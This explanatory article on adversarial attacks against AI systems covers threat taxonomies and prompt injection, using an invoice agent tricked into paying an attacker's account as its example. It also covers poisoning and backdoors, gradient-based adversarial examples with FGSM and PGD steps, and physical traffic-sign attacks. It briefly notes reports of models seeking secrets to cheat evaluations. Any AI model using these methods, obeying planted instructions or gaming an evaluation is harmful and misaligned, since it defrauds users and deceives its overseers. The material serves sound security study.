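# Adversarial attacks on AI decision-making: taking control, exploiting software flaws and inducing mistakes

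## The decisions an AI system makes and the ways to attack them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to change what the system decides. The decision can be a label (this email is spam), a number (a credit limit) or an action such as a bank transfer. Organisations leave many such decisions to software that learned its behaviour from examples, and anyone who can steer that software can use its authority. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace attacks on training data back to 2006, when the target was a program that generated signatures for computer worms. They report that more than 11,354 references had been added to the literature between 2021 and July 2024. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI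 agents, reports that the academic literature is extensive but that relatively few incidents have been documented in operational systems.

### From training data to a payment

A company might use an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and approve payments, which is close to current practice. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, from PYMNTS, describes the risk from finance software that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, tasks that companies have long divided among different employees.

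The system is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program feeds examples to the function and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. The resulting behaviour is spread across the weights rather than written down as rules, so a trained model contains no line of code that says to reject an invoice when the account number differs from the supplier's record.

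A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Developers usually first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

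The finished weights are stored in a file. Serving software loads the file into memory, accepts requests and returns answers. Each request carries a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. For the invoice system, the prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the accounts clerk's request and the text of the invoice. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

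A model's answer can't move money by itself, so to pay invoices the company needs an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The program that runs the model checks each output. If the output names a tool, the program calls it with the details the model filled in, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. For one invoice, the model might request the supplier's record, compare bank accounts, look up the purchase order and finally output a call to the payment function with an amount and a recipient.

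An adversary can intervene at every point on this path:

- Someone who can add to the training data can poison it, and may leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a chosen trigger.
- A supplier of the model file, or an intruder who can rewrite it, can change the weights directly.
- The serving software is an ordinary program with ordinary programming errors.
- The input is open to anyone who can send the company an invoice, including one that carries instructions for the model (prompt injection).
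- After the model has answered, the surrounding program may turn its text into a command that no person checks.

What an attacker needs varies greatly between these positions. An attacker needs access to wherever the company gets or keeps a model file to rewrite it, but needs only an email address to send an invoice.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers classify the harm from an attack by the property it violates: confidentiality, availability or integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service. Integrity, for an AI system, means that its decisions are those its legitimate owner and user intended, unaltered by an adversary. Violating one property can help an attacker violate another. For example, an attacker who copies a model from its answers has broken confidentiality, and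 can then use the copy to prepare inputs that cause the original to make mistakes.

Integrity of a decision is a stronger property than integrity of data, as payments show. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an agent draws up a payment mandate, a record of what it may buy, and a cryptographic signature then protects the mandate against later changes. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a red-teaming study of the protocol, in which researchers played the attacker. The model that interprets the user's wishes also constructs the mandate, so instructions hidden in product descriptions can influence the model before anyone signs. The signature is then valid and the record is intact, but the user did not intend the purchase.

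The definition names both owner and user because their intentions can differ. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, so if it succeeds, the user gets what they wanted. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a separate goal, which they call misuse enablement. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), classifies bypassing safeguards as a loss of integrity (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). The guide's classification fits the definition better, since the owner's intention has failed even if nobody deceived the user.

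### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by the type of AI system it targets, the stage of the system's life cycle when it occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

One taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It divides the life cycle into a training stage and a deployment stage. Attackers may aim to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality) or, with generative systems, to enable misuse. The taxonomy defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker.

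Capabilities describe what the attacker can access or control. The list for generative systems includes control of training data, control of the model, query access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs) and control of resources, meaning documents or web pages the model reads while it works. The list for predictive systems also includes control of the inputs at deployment and of the learning algorithm's source code.

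Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about it, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Few outsiders know everything about a company's private model, but researchers still run white-box attacks because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

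Together these properties make up most of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a dishonest supplier who hides text in an invoice attacks a generative system at deployment, aims to violate its integrity, uses resource control, and may know almost nothing about the system. A temporary worker who labels old invoices as honest or fraudulent for the next round of training may want the same false payment, but attacks at the training stage through control of the data. Screening incoming invoices for hidden text would not stop the worker, so a claim that a system is "secure" means little without a description of the attacker.

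Kiribuchi and colleagues find the NIST scheme thorough and repetitive. Indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", they point out, are the same attack under two goals, and model poisoning carries three separate identifiers. They group attacks by technical method instead, and arrive at eleven types:

- model extraction, which copies a model through its answers
- the gathering of information about training data
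- model poisoning
- data poisoning
- evasion, which uses adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer
- energy-latency attacks, which waste computing power
- prompt stealing
- prompt injection
- code injection, which hides executable code in a model
- adversarial fine-tuning, which can strip out safeguards through further training
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip

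They count code injection and adversarial fine-tuning as gaps in NIST's coverage. This slightly overstates the gap on fine-tuning. NIST's index has no entry for it, but the report describes fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

In their own table, seven of the eleven types can damage integrity; the other four steal information or waste resources. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) expands the list to twelve types by adding knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in a store of documents that the model uses. It also widens Rowhammer into a broader class of side-channel attacks, in which someone with access to the operating environment observes or disturbs the machine. Eight of the twelve types can damage integrity.

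NIST leaves conventional cyberattacks on the platforms that run AI to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, and Japan AISI assumes that ordinary defences against them are in place. That division is sensible for reference works, but an account of attacks on decisions has to include conventional attacks because they can corrupt decisions too. For example, the invoice model might read the account number correctly, but an intruder in the serving software could change it before it reaches the bank. *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes that AI systems have security flaws like any other software; public ones receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

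### Which weakness, and what the attacker gains

There are three kinds of attack on an AI system's decisions. An attacker can take control of the system, so that it carries out the attacker's instructions. An attacker can also exploit a software or hardware flaw, using an error in code or configuration, or a physical weakness in a chip, to do something the system is not supposed to allow. Finally, an attacker can induce a mistake, so that the model still performs its intended task but gets the answer wrong.

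"Exploiting software flaws" describes the weakness an attacker used, while "taking control" and "inducing mistakes" describe what the attacker gained. A break-in through the serving software that ends in a forged payment therefore belongs under two of these headings. It is clearer to classify every attack by both its method and its result. An attack can work through behaviour that the model learned or through the code and hardware that run the model. Its result can be an error or an action the attacker chose.

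| Weakness used | Attacker gains an error | Attacker gains a chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Adversarial examples; poisoned data that spoils certain answers; false statements in material the model reads | Prompt injection that hijacks an agent; a backdoor whose trigger sets off an action |
| Code and hardware | Changed bits in memory that damage the weights; a faulty file reader that passes on the wrong text | Code hidden in a model file; a server flaw that lets an intruder issue commands |

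Other recent work also separates means from results. Kiribuchi and colleagues prefer the term "prompt injection" to "jailbreak" because it describes a mechanism rather than a result, and one mechanism can serve several ends. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) assigns every attack on an agent to one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism and records objectives and impacts separately. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead sort attacks by the direction in which influence flows between data and models, which puts poisoning and jailbreaks in the same class. Their approach helps trace how one attack sets up another, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know what a successful attacker could do with its bank account.

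The invoice agent can fail in all four cells.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, contains a nearly exact case of an error induced through learned behaviour. The agent must compare invoices with a supplier list and purchase orders and report signs of fraud. The test leaves the user's request unchanged but adds a note to the agent's working files, claiming that the accounts department has already reviewed certain mismatched bank accounts and found an innocent cause. If the attack works, the agent still writes its fraud report in the proper format but omits real mismatches.

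*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents, describes how an attacker could use the same learned behaviour to steal a payment. An invoice that looks legitimate contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and the payment then goes to the attacker. This is hijacking, because the agent takes an action that the attacker chose and the user did not want. *A2AS* presents the theft as a scenario and gives no measured success rate.

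The code and hardware cells need a hypothetical version of the example. Suppose the company runs its model on a machine where an attacker can disturb the memory. Changing bits in memory alters the model's weights and makes the fraud check less accurate, so it misses a mismatched account. Kiribuchi and colleagues list published demonstrations in which Rowhammer made image classifiers and language models malfunction, but all of them assume access to physical memory. A criminal whose only contact with the company is by email would struggle to get that access.

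An attacker who wants a particular action could instead put executable code in a model file that the company downloads. When the serving software loads the file, the code runs, finds the agent's credentials and sends a payment. The model has made no decision. Its weights may be sound, and testing its answers to a thousand difficult invoices would not reveal a problem.

Some attacks are hard to assign to a single column of the table. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts two attacks on a payment assistant. In the first, planted text orders the agent to drop the user's transfer and pay a bill instead. In the second, the agent chooses the right function and recipient, but planted text misstates the total of a shared expense, so the agent transfers half of a false sum. The first attack plainly produces a chosen action. The second is harder to classify because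 it looks like a mistake by the agent but also like a theft to an outside observer. A workable test is whether the agent followed a foreign instruction or did its own task using false information. By that test, the inflated transfer is an induced mistake.

An attack can also cross from one row to another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes privilege escalation as a way to achieve other goals. In privilege escalation, the attacker uses an agent's access to do what they could not do directly. The survey's example starts with text input and ends with code running on the host computer. Such an attack acts first on learned behaviour and then on the machine, and a defender has a chance to stop it at either point.

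### Errors that no adversary caused

An attack requires someone who wanted the wrong decision and did something to bring it about, so a wrong decision alone is not evidence of one. An AI system can also go wrong without an adversary. The invoice agent may misread a blurred scan and pay ten times the sum due. Worse, if it has orders to clear the queue by the end of the month, it might mark invoices as checked without checking them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses preliminary reports that models sought internet access and secret information in order to cheat an evaluation, which would also be harmful conduct that no adversary prompted.

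The distinction changes how to calculate risk. Suppose the agent errs on one ordinary invoice in a thousand and handles 200 a day. The company can expect an error about every five days, and usually no one will be in a position to profit from it. An attacker who discovers a kind of invoice that reliably fails can send that kind every time, with the attacker's own account number on it. The one-in-a-thousand rate applies to invoices that arrive by chance and doesn't limit how often the agent fails on invoices someone has selected. Vassilev and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy, which is average-case performance, from robustness, which is worst-case performance, and note that improving one can reduce the other.

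Public records often don't separate attacks from accidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI Incident Database, a community archive of harms and near-harms that held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Its cases include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash". Contributors can record an attacker's intent, but the field is optional and most reports contain only basic facts, so the total is not a count of attacks. The paper also cites a study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in that database and in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. That figure is a minimum, and the real total is unknown, because many attacks go unreported and others are discovered only long after the system went into use.

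## Inputs altered to cause mistakes

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model can still change its answers by altering those inputs. Vassilev and colleagues date the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the general method for finding such examples to 2013, when two research groups discovered it independently. Much of the later research uses photographs, because a program can change a pixel's brightness so slightly that a person may not notice.

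### The formal definition

The definition starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss L(x, y) is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer y for the input x, and large when it gives a low one. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. In the formulation that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

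maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scanned invoice, and δ is a list of the same length that gives the change to each number. The size of the whole change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. If the model answers x correctly and x + δ wrongly, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets every pixel in an ordinary digital image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps of brightness. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. A claim that a model resists changes up to ε therefore means little without a stated norm. An attacker can also set no limit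 and look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, as one of the 2013 groups did.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer t that the attacker chose in advance. To find a targeted example, the attacker lowers the loss on t instead of raising the loss on y, within the same limit ε. The two kinds of attack are the same if the model has only two possible answers, but they differ when there are more. For example, someone trying to avoid recognition by a camera can be mistaken for anybody else, but someone trying to enter another person's account has to be mistaken for its owner. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that served both purposes against face recognition.

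In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the model's answer. By the test that the previous section applied to an inflated bank transfer, this is an induced mistake rather than control. The model does not follow instructions from the attacker and continues its own task of labelling inputs. The attacker can choose only from the answers the model already has. If those are "genuine" and "forged", getting a forged invoice labelled "genuine" may be worth as much to the attacker as control of the payment system, but no choice of label can make the model open a new supplier account.

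That restriction doesn't apply when the model's output is free text. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which Carlini and Wagner could make a speech recognition model transcribe a recording as any text they chose by altering the recording very slightly. If a company passes the transcript to an agent as a user's request, the transcription mistake lets an attacker hijack the agent with an instruction that no user spoke.

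### Why many small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. A logistic classifier then turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 inputs from an invoice, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a forged invoice gets a score of 1. The classifier calls it forged with 73% confidence. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.02, so they lower the inputs with positive weights by 0.02 and raise those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. All 1,000 together lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, and the classifier's confidence falls from 73% to 27%.

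Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06 and leaving the confidence between roughly 72% and 74%. A classifier can therefore work for years despite dust on the scanner and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by up to ε, and the weights have average size m, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. With ten times as many inputs of the same weight, changes of 0.002 would have been enough to deceive the invoice classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the rule on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale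 where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

### Finding the change with gradients

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, so an attacker cannot read off one weight for each input. The attacker can instead compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. Training software already computes gradients for the weights, and the same procedure works for the inputs.

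The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

1. Run the model on the original input x and compute the loss for the correct answer y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input.
3. Discard the sizes of these numbers and keep only their signs.
4. Add ε to each input whose sign is positive and subtract ε from each input whose sign is negative.

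The altered input is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. For the linear invoice classifier, this produces the change worked out above, and no other change within the limit increases the loss more. For a deep network, it only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near x.

Even so, the approximation was good enough to defeat the networks of 2014. One of them misclassified 89.4% of altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. A rule that sent uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of these. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two copies of the network on digits with random noise of the same size. The error rates on adversarial examples were still 86.2% and 90.4%, as the invoice arithmetic would lead one to expect. (Training on adversarial examples themselves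 works better, and belongs with the other defences.)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with many small steps:

1. Start from the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current input and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. In a targeted attack, move it in the direction that lowers the loss on t.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
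4. Compute a new gradient at the new input and repeat.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. A pixel with brightness 100 might move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, outside the limit, so the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the pixel moves back to 106. Because PGD can reverse, it can follow a curved loss, which a single step cannot do.

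Nakkiran attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as dogs and aeroplanes. One run of ten steps per image produced the chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a larger network on the same photographs with runs of 100 steps. The network correctly classified 94.1% of unaltered images, 3.7% when changes were limited to 3/255, and 0.7% when the limit was 8/255. Both networks had only ordinary training. A low success rate against another network would be harder to interpret, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum it searches for.

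Text and computer files are harder to alter than photographs. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but a word can't be changed by such a small amount. Vassilev and colleagues note that altered text has to keep its meaning, and that altered programs and network traffic have to respect the constraints of their application. Methods taken directly from image attacks often break those constraints. An attacker who sends a scanned invoice can freely change the shading of the paper, but the dates and totals still have to make sense.

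### Attacks without access to the model

The gradient methods need the model's weights. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs if the service returns confidence scores. The attacker alters the input slightly, submits it, and measures how much the score changes. Testing each pixel of an image separately would take thousands of queries per step, so practical methods change many pixels at once and use the results to estimate how to alter the image.

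Some services return only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues list the Boundary Attack among the earliest methods for attacking them. It takes random steps along the border between right and wrong answers, rejecting any step that makes the model answer correctly, and moves closer to the original image while the label stays wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a public image service, but that many queries from one supplier would be conspicuous in an accounts department.

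An attacker can avoid most of these queries through transfer. They train a substitute model for the same task, run a white-box attack on it, and send the resulting input to the real target. Some attackers use the target's answers to train the substitute, while others train several substitutes without querying the target. Nakkiran found that targeted examples for one network also produced the chosen wrong answer in a freshly trained network of the same design 52.1% of the time with a limit on the maximum norm and 82.5% with a limit on the Euclidean norm, with a single attempt per image. Those conditions favour the attacker because both networks had the same design and learned from the same photographs, whereas a company's private model may differ from the substitute in both respects.

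An attacker can also use a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors when added to most images. Vassilev and colleagues report that these perturbations carry over between network designs too, so an attacker could prepare one and reuse it.

Fraudsters may not need optimised attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Fraudsters had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. This is good evidence that fraudsters use simple methods, but weak evidence that optimised attacks are rare, because such attacks often produce confident wrong answers and the sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed.

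### The linearity account

Early explanations blamed overfitting, in which a network memorises chance details of its training data, or extreme nonlinearity, in which its output changes erratically between training examples. Neither readily explains why separately trained networks fail on the same altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear invoice classifier. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, so small changes to an input add up in a deep network too.

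Several results from Goodfellow and colleagues support the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A method derived from linear models fooled deep networks using one gradient. When they increased the size of the change, ε, along the gradient direction, the wrong answers persisted over a wide range instead of appearing in isolated pockets. The explanation also accounts for why the same adversarial example can fool different models, since models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. To test this, they created adversarial examples for a deep network and ran them through two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of shared mistakes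 but did not explain all of them.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear account of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, whereas they should share one if the linear account were literally true. The line between them also crossed more region borders than a line in a random direction.

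That result refutes the literal claim about deep networks, as the paper acknowledges. The arithmetic of the linear example still holds, and a looser version of the account may hold too, because the number of borders does not measure how sharply the network bends at each one. More importantly, the linearity account explains how small changes combine but not why training makes a network sensitive to those particular changes.

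### The fragile features account

Ilyas and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has picked the worst allowed change δ for every image. A useful feature that is not robust is fragile (their term is "non-robust").

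Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use faint patterns invisible to people just as readily as it uses a tail or ears. On this account, an attacker makes an adversarial example by changing an image's faint patterns to those of another class and leaving the tail and ears alone. The network isn't malfunctioning when it follows these patterns, because they predict the right answer on ordinary photographs.

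The main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new class and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. To a person, a photograph of a dog now carries the label "cat".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images and labels only.
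5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the second network scored 63.3% when the new classes were random. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harsher version in which all images from the same class got the same new label, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call every dog a cat and do worse than guessing on the real test. The network scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

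The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because different networks learn the same fragile features from similar data and an attack on those features works against all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those images.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

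Goh pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a small alteration can also nudge robust features towards the new label. With random labels, the second network could learn something from even a slight nudge, which might account for some of the 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can happen, but replied that the harsher version controls for it because its visible features consistently point to the wrong label. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

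Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers, without changing any pixels. A new network trained only on these photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so a second network can partly reconstruct the first. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is what they had claimed, because a reconstruction can only do well on new photographs if the first network's features were useful. Their reply is reasonable, but Wallace's result means that successful learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of fragile features.

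Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He changed the PGD step so that it pushed one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten other networks on the right one. The attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the harsher relabelling experiment with these images, the second network scored 2.5% on the correct labels, compared with 23.7% with standard PGD. He also built a task with no fragile direction in the data, sorting nearly black images from nearly white ones. When a tenth of the training labels were wrong, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter a fully trained network's answer for almost every test image, though a simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9.

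Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features, and that the failure to transfer supported their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. They also maintained that networks trained on the relabelled images relied more on the fragile features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's results for standard PGD only partly support this. With a Euclidean limit, the second network scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With a limit on the maximum norm, it scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, which suggests that visible shapes had the larger influence.

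Fragile features may also be less useful than they seem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. Fragile features became much less useful, while robust features remained useful. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, Ilyas and colleagues are right that labelled training picks up these features, but the data alone is less to blame than their account implies.

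Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each explanation applies. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an altered image also changed the copies' answers. If it did, they took the alteration to use features that all the copies had learned, and if their answers hardly changed, they classed the image as a bug of the one network. With changes limited to 3/255, 39.6% of successful examples had little effect on the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Both causes therefore exist in the same network, and the size of the change largely determines which one an ordinary attack exploits.

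Crawford and colleagues made a set of examples designed not to transfer and applied the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts they had used in training. The model then gave the correct answer for about 86% of these examples, but it still gave the attacker's answer for 95% of ordinary PGD examples. An attacker whose image will pass through a scanner or camera would therefore probably do better with shared features than with bugs.

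### Errors the definition excludes

An accidental error, such as a misread scan, is not an adversarial example, because nobody chose a δ. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. The formula also doesn't cover the attacker from the previous section who keeps sending a kind of invoice that reliably fails. That is an attack on integrity, but the attacker selects an input without altering it.

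Unfamiliar inputs fall outside the definition for a different reason. A picture of random noise, for example, has no correct label y, so the loss in the definition has no value. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 such images to a network that recognised handwritten digits. It assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. An attacker can still exploit this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues could turn noise into an "image" of a chosen class, usually with a single gradient step. The remedy is also different, since the model needs a way to reject inputs as well as a better way to classify them.

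The definition is least clear when the altered image also fools people. It assumes that y remains the correct answer for every change up to ε, and people usually judge whether it does. If a fraudster adds a stroke to a printed 1 so that it becomes a 7, a clerk and the model will both correctly read 7. The fraud is then a forgery, and the model has made no mistake. If faint shading instead makes both of them read 7 when the printed digit is still a 1, both are wrong, and the image meets the formal definition as long as the shading is within ε. The formula does not depend on whether the image also fools people, but this matters a great deal to a company that relies on a clerk to catch the model's errors.

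These cases show that ε is an imperfect substitute for what people care about, which is whether the input still means the same thing. Stickers on a road sign can be large and obvious without obscuring its meaning to drivers, while altering one digit in an invoice total changes the meaning but affects very few pixels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people chose the measure of similarity and training never included it.

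### Models that read images and text

Most of the percentages above come from small classifiers that sort images into a few classes. Even the 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues used such networks, on tiny photographs and house numbers. These results are good evidence about the mechanism, but they do not show how often an attack would succeed against a current language model that reads a scanned invoice.

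The same mechanism should work on language models that accept images. Such a model converts the pixels into lists of numbers and processes them together with the text. The pixels can still change by small amounts, so an attacker with the weights can still compute a gradient. Because the output is free text, the target t can be a whole sentence or a call to a payment function. A targeted attack could therefore turn a misread input into an action, as the attack on speech recognition could.

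Recent surveys report mixed results on how well models that take both images and text resist attack. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cite several papers in which combining images and text provided some resilience, and others in which attacks on both at once succeeded. They call the resilience of such models an open challenge. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) find that defences tuned to one fixed attack often perform worse against attacks that adapt, are new, or cross between images and text. Some of the detectors they list check whether an image matches the accompanying text. This helps if the attacker controls only one of the two, but a dishonest supplier writes both the invoice and the email it is attached to.

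## Induced mistakes in vehicles and game-playing systems

A wrong label does no harm until another part of the system acts on it. In an automated vehicle, a camera sends perhaps 20 images a second to an object detector, a neural network that locates and labels the things in each image. Tracking software links the labels from one image to the next, so that the system doesn't lose track of a sign because of one blurred image. A planner then chooses a speed and a path, and a controller turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. If an attacker fools the detector in only one image, the tracker may discard the wrong label.

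The kind of mistake matters as well as its duration, since reading a speed limit of 60 as 70 may change very little. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) chooses which sign misreadings to cause based on how the car would respond. A car brakes if it reads every speed limit as the lowest one and accelerates if it reads them all as the highest. If it reads a stop sign as a speed limit, it has no cue to stop.

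*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) describes errors that spread from perception to the choice of action and then to the controls. Its own experiments used only image classifiers, so they don't measure how often this happens in a vehicle.

### Early attacks on signs and lane markings

An attacker who alters a real sign can't control each pixel the camera records, and the sign has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so researchers optimise one printed pattern over many views. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six published patch or poster attacks that worked in the physical world. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign stop the detector from finding it. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the detector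 report a sign that isn't there. Zhao and colleagues (2019), for example, made a fake stop sign with one pattern nested inside another, the inner for short distances and the outer for long ones.

Three of the hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues (2022), also worked on models other than the one used to design them. Their reported success rates were 60.5% to 98.8% on the original model and 18.9% to 89.8% on other models.

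Some attacks target a car's steering by misleading its lane detector. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, cite a 2021 attack by Sato and colleagues on automated lane centring that used patterns resembling dirt on the road. A car that steers by the lines it detects could drift even if it reads every sign correctly.

These demonstrations led to alarming predictions. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light. He wrote that doing this at the largest city intersections would bring the transport system "to its knees". Most of the evidence at the time came from research models, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit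 signs.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether the three hiding attacks also work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four popular models, put up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park, and drove past at 5 mph. Because manufacturers keep their detectors secret, the researchers built each attack against two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, this made 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

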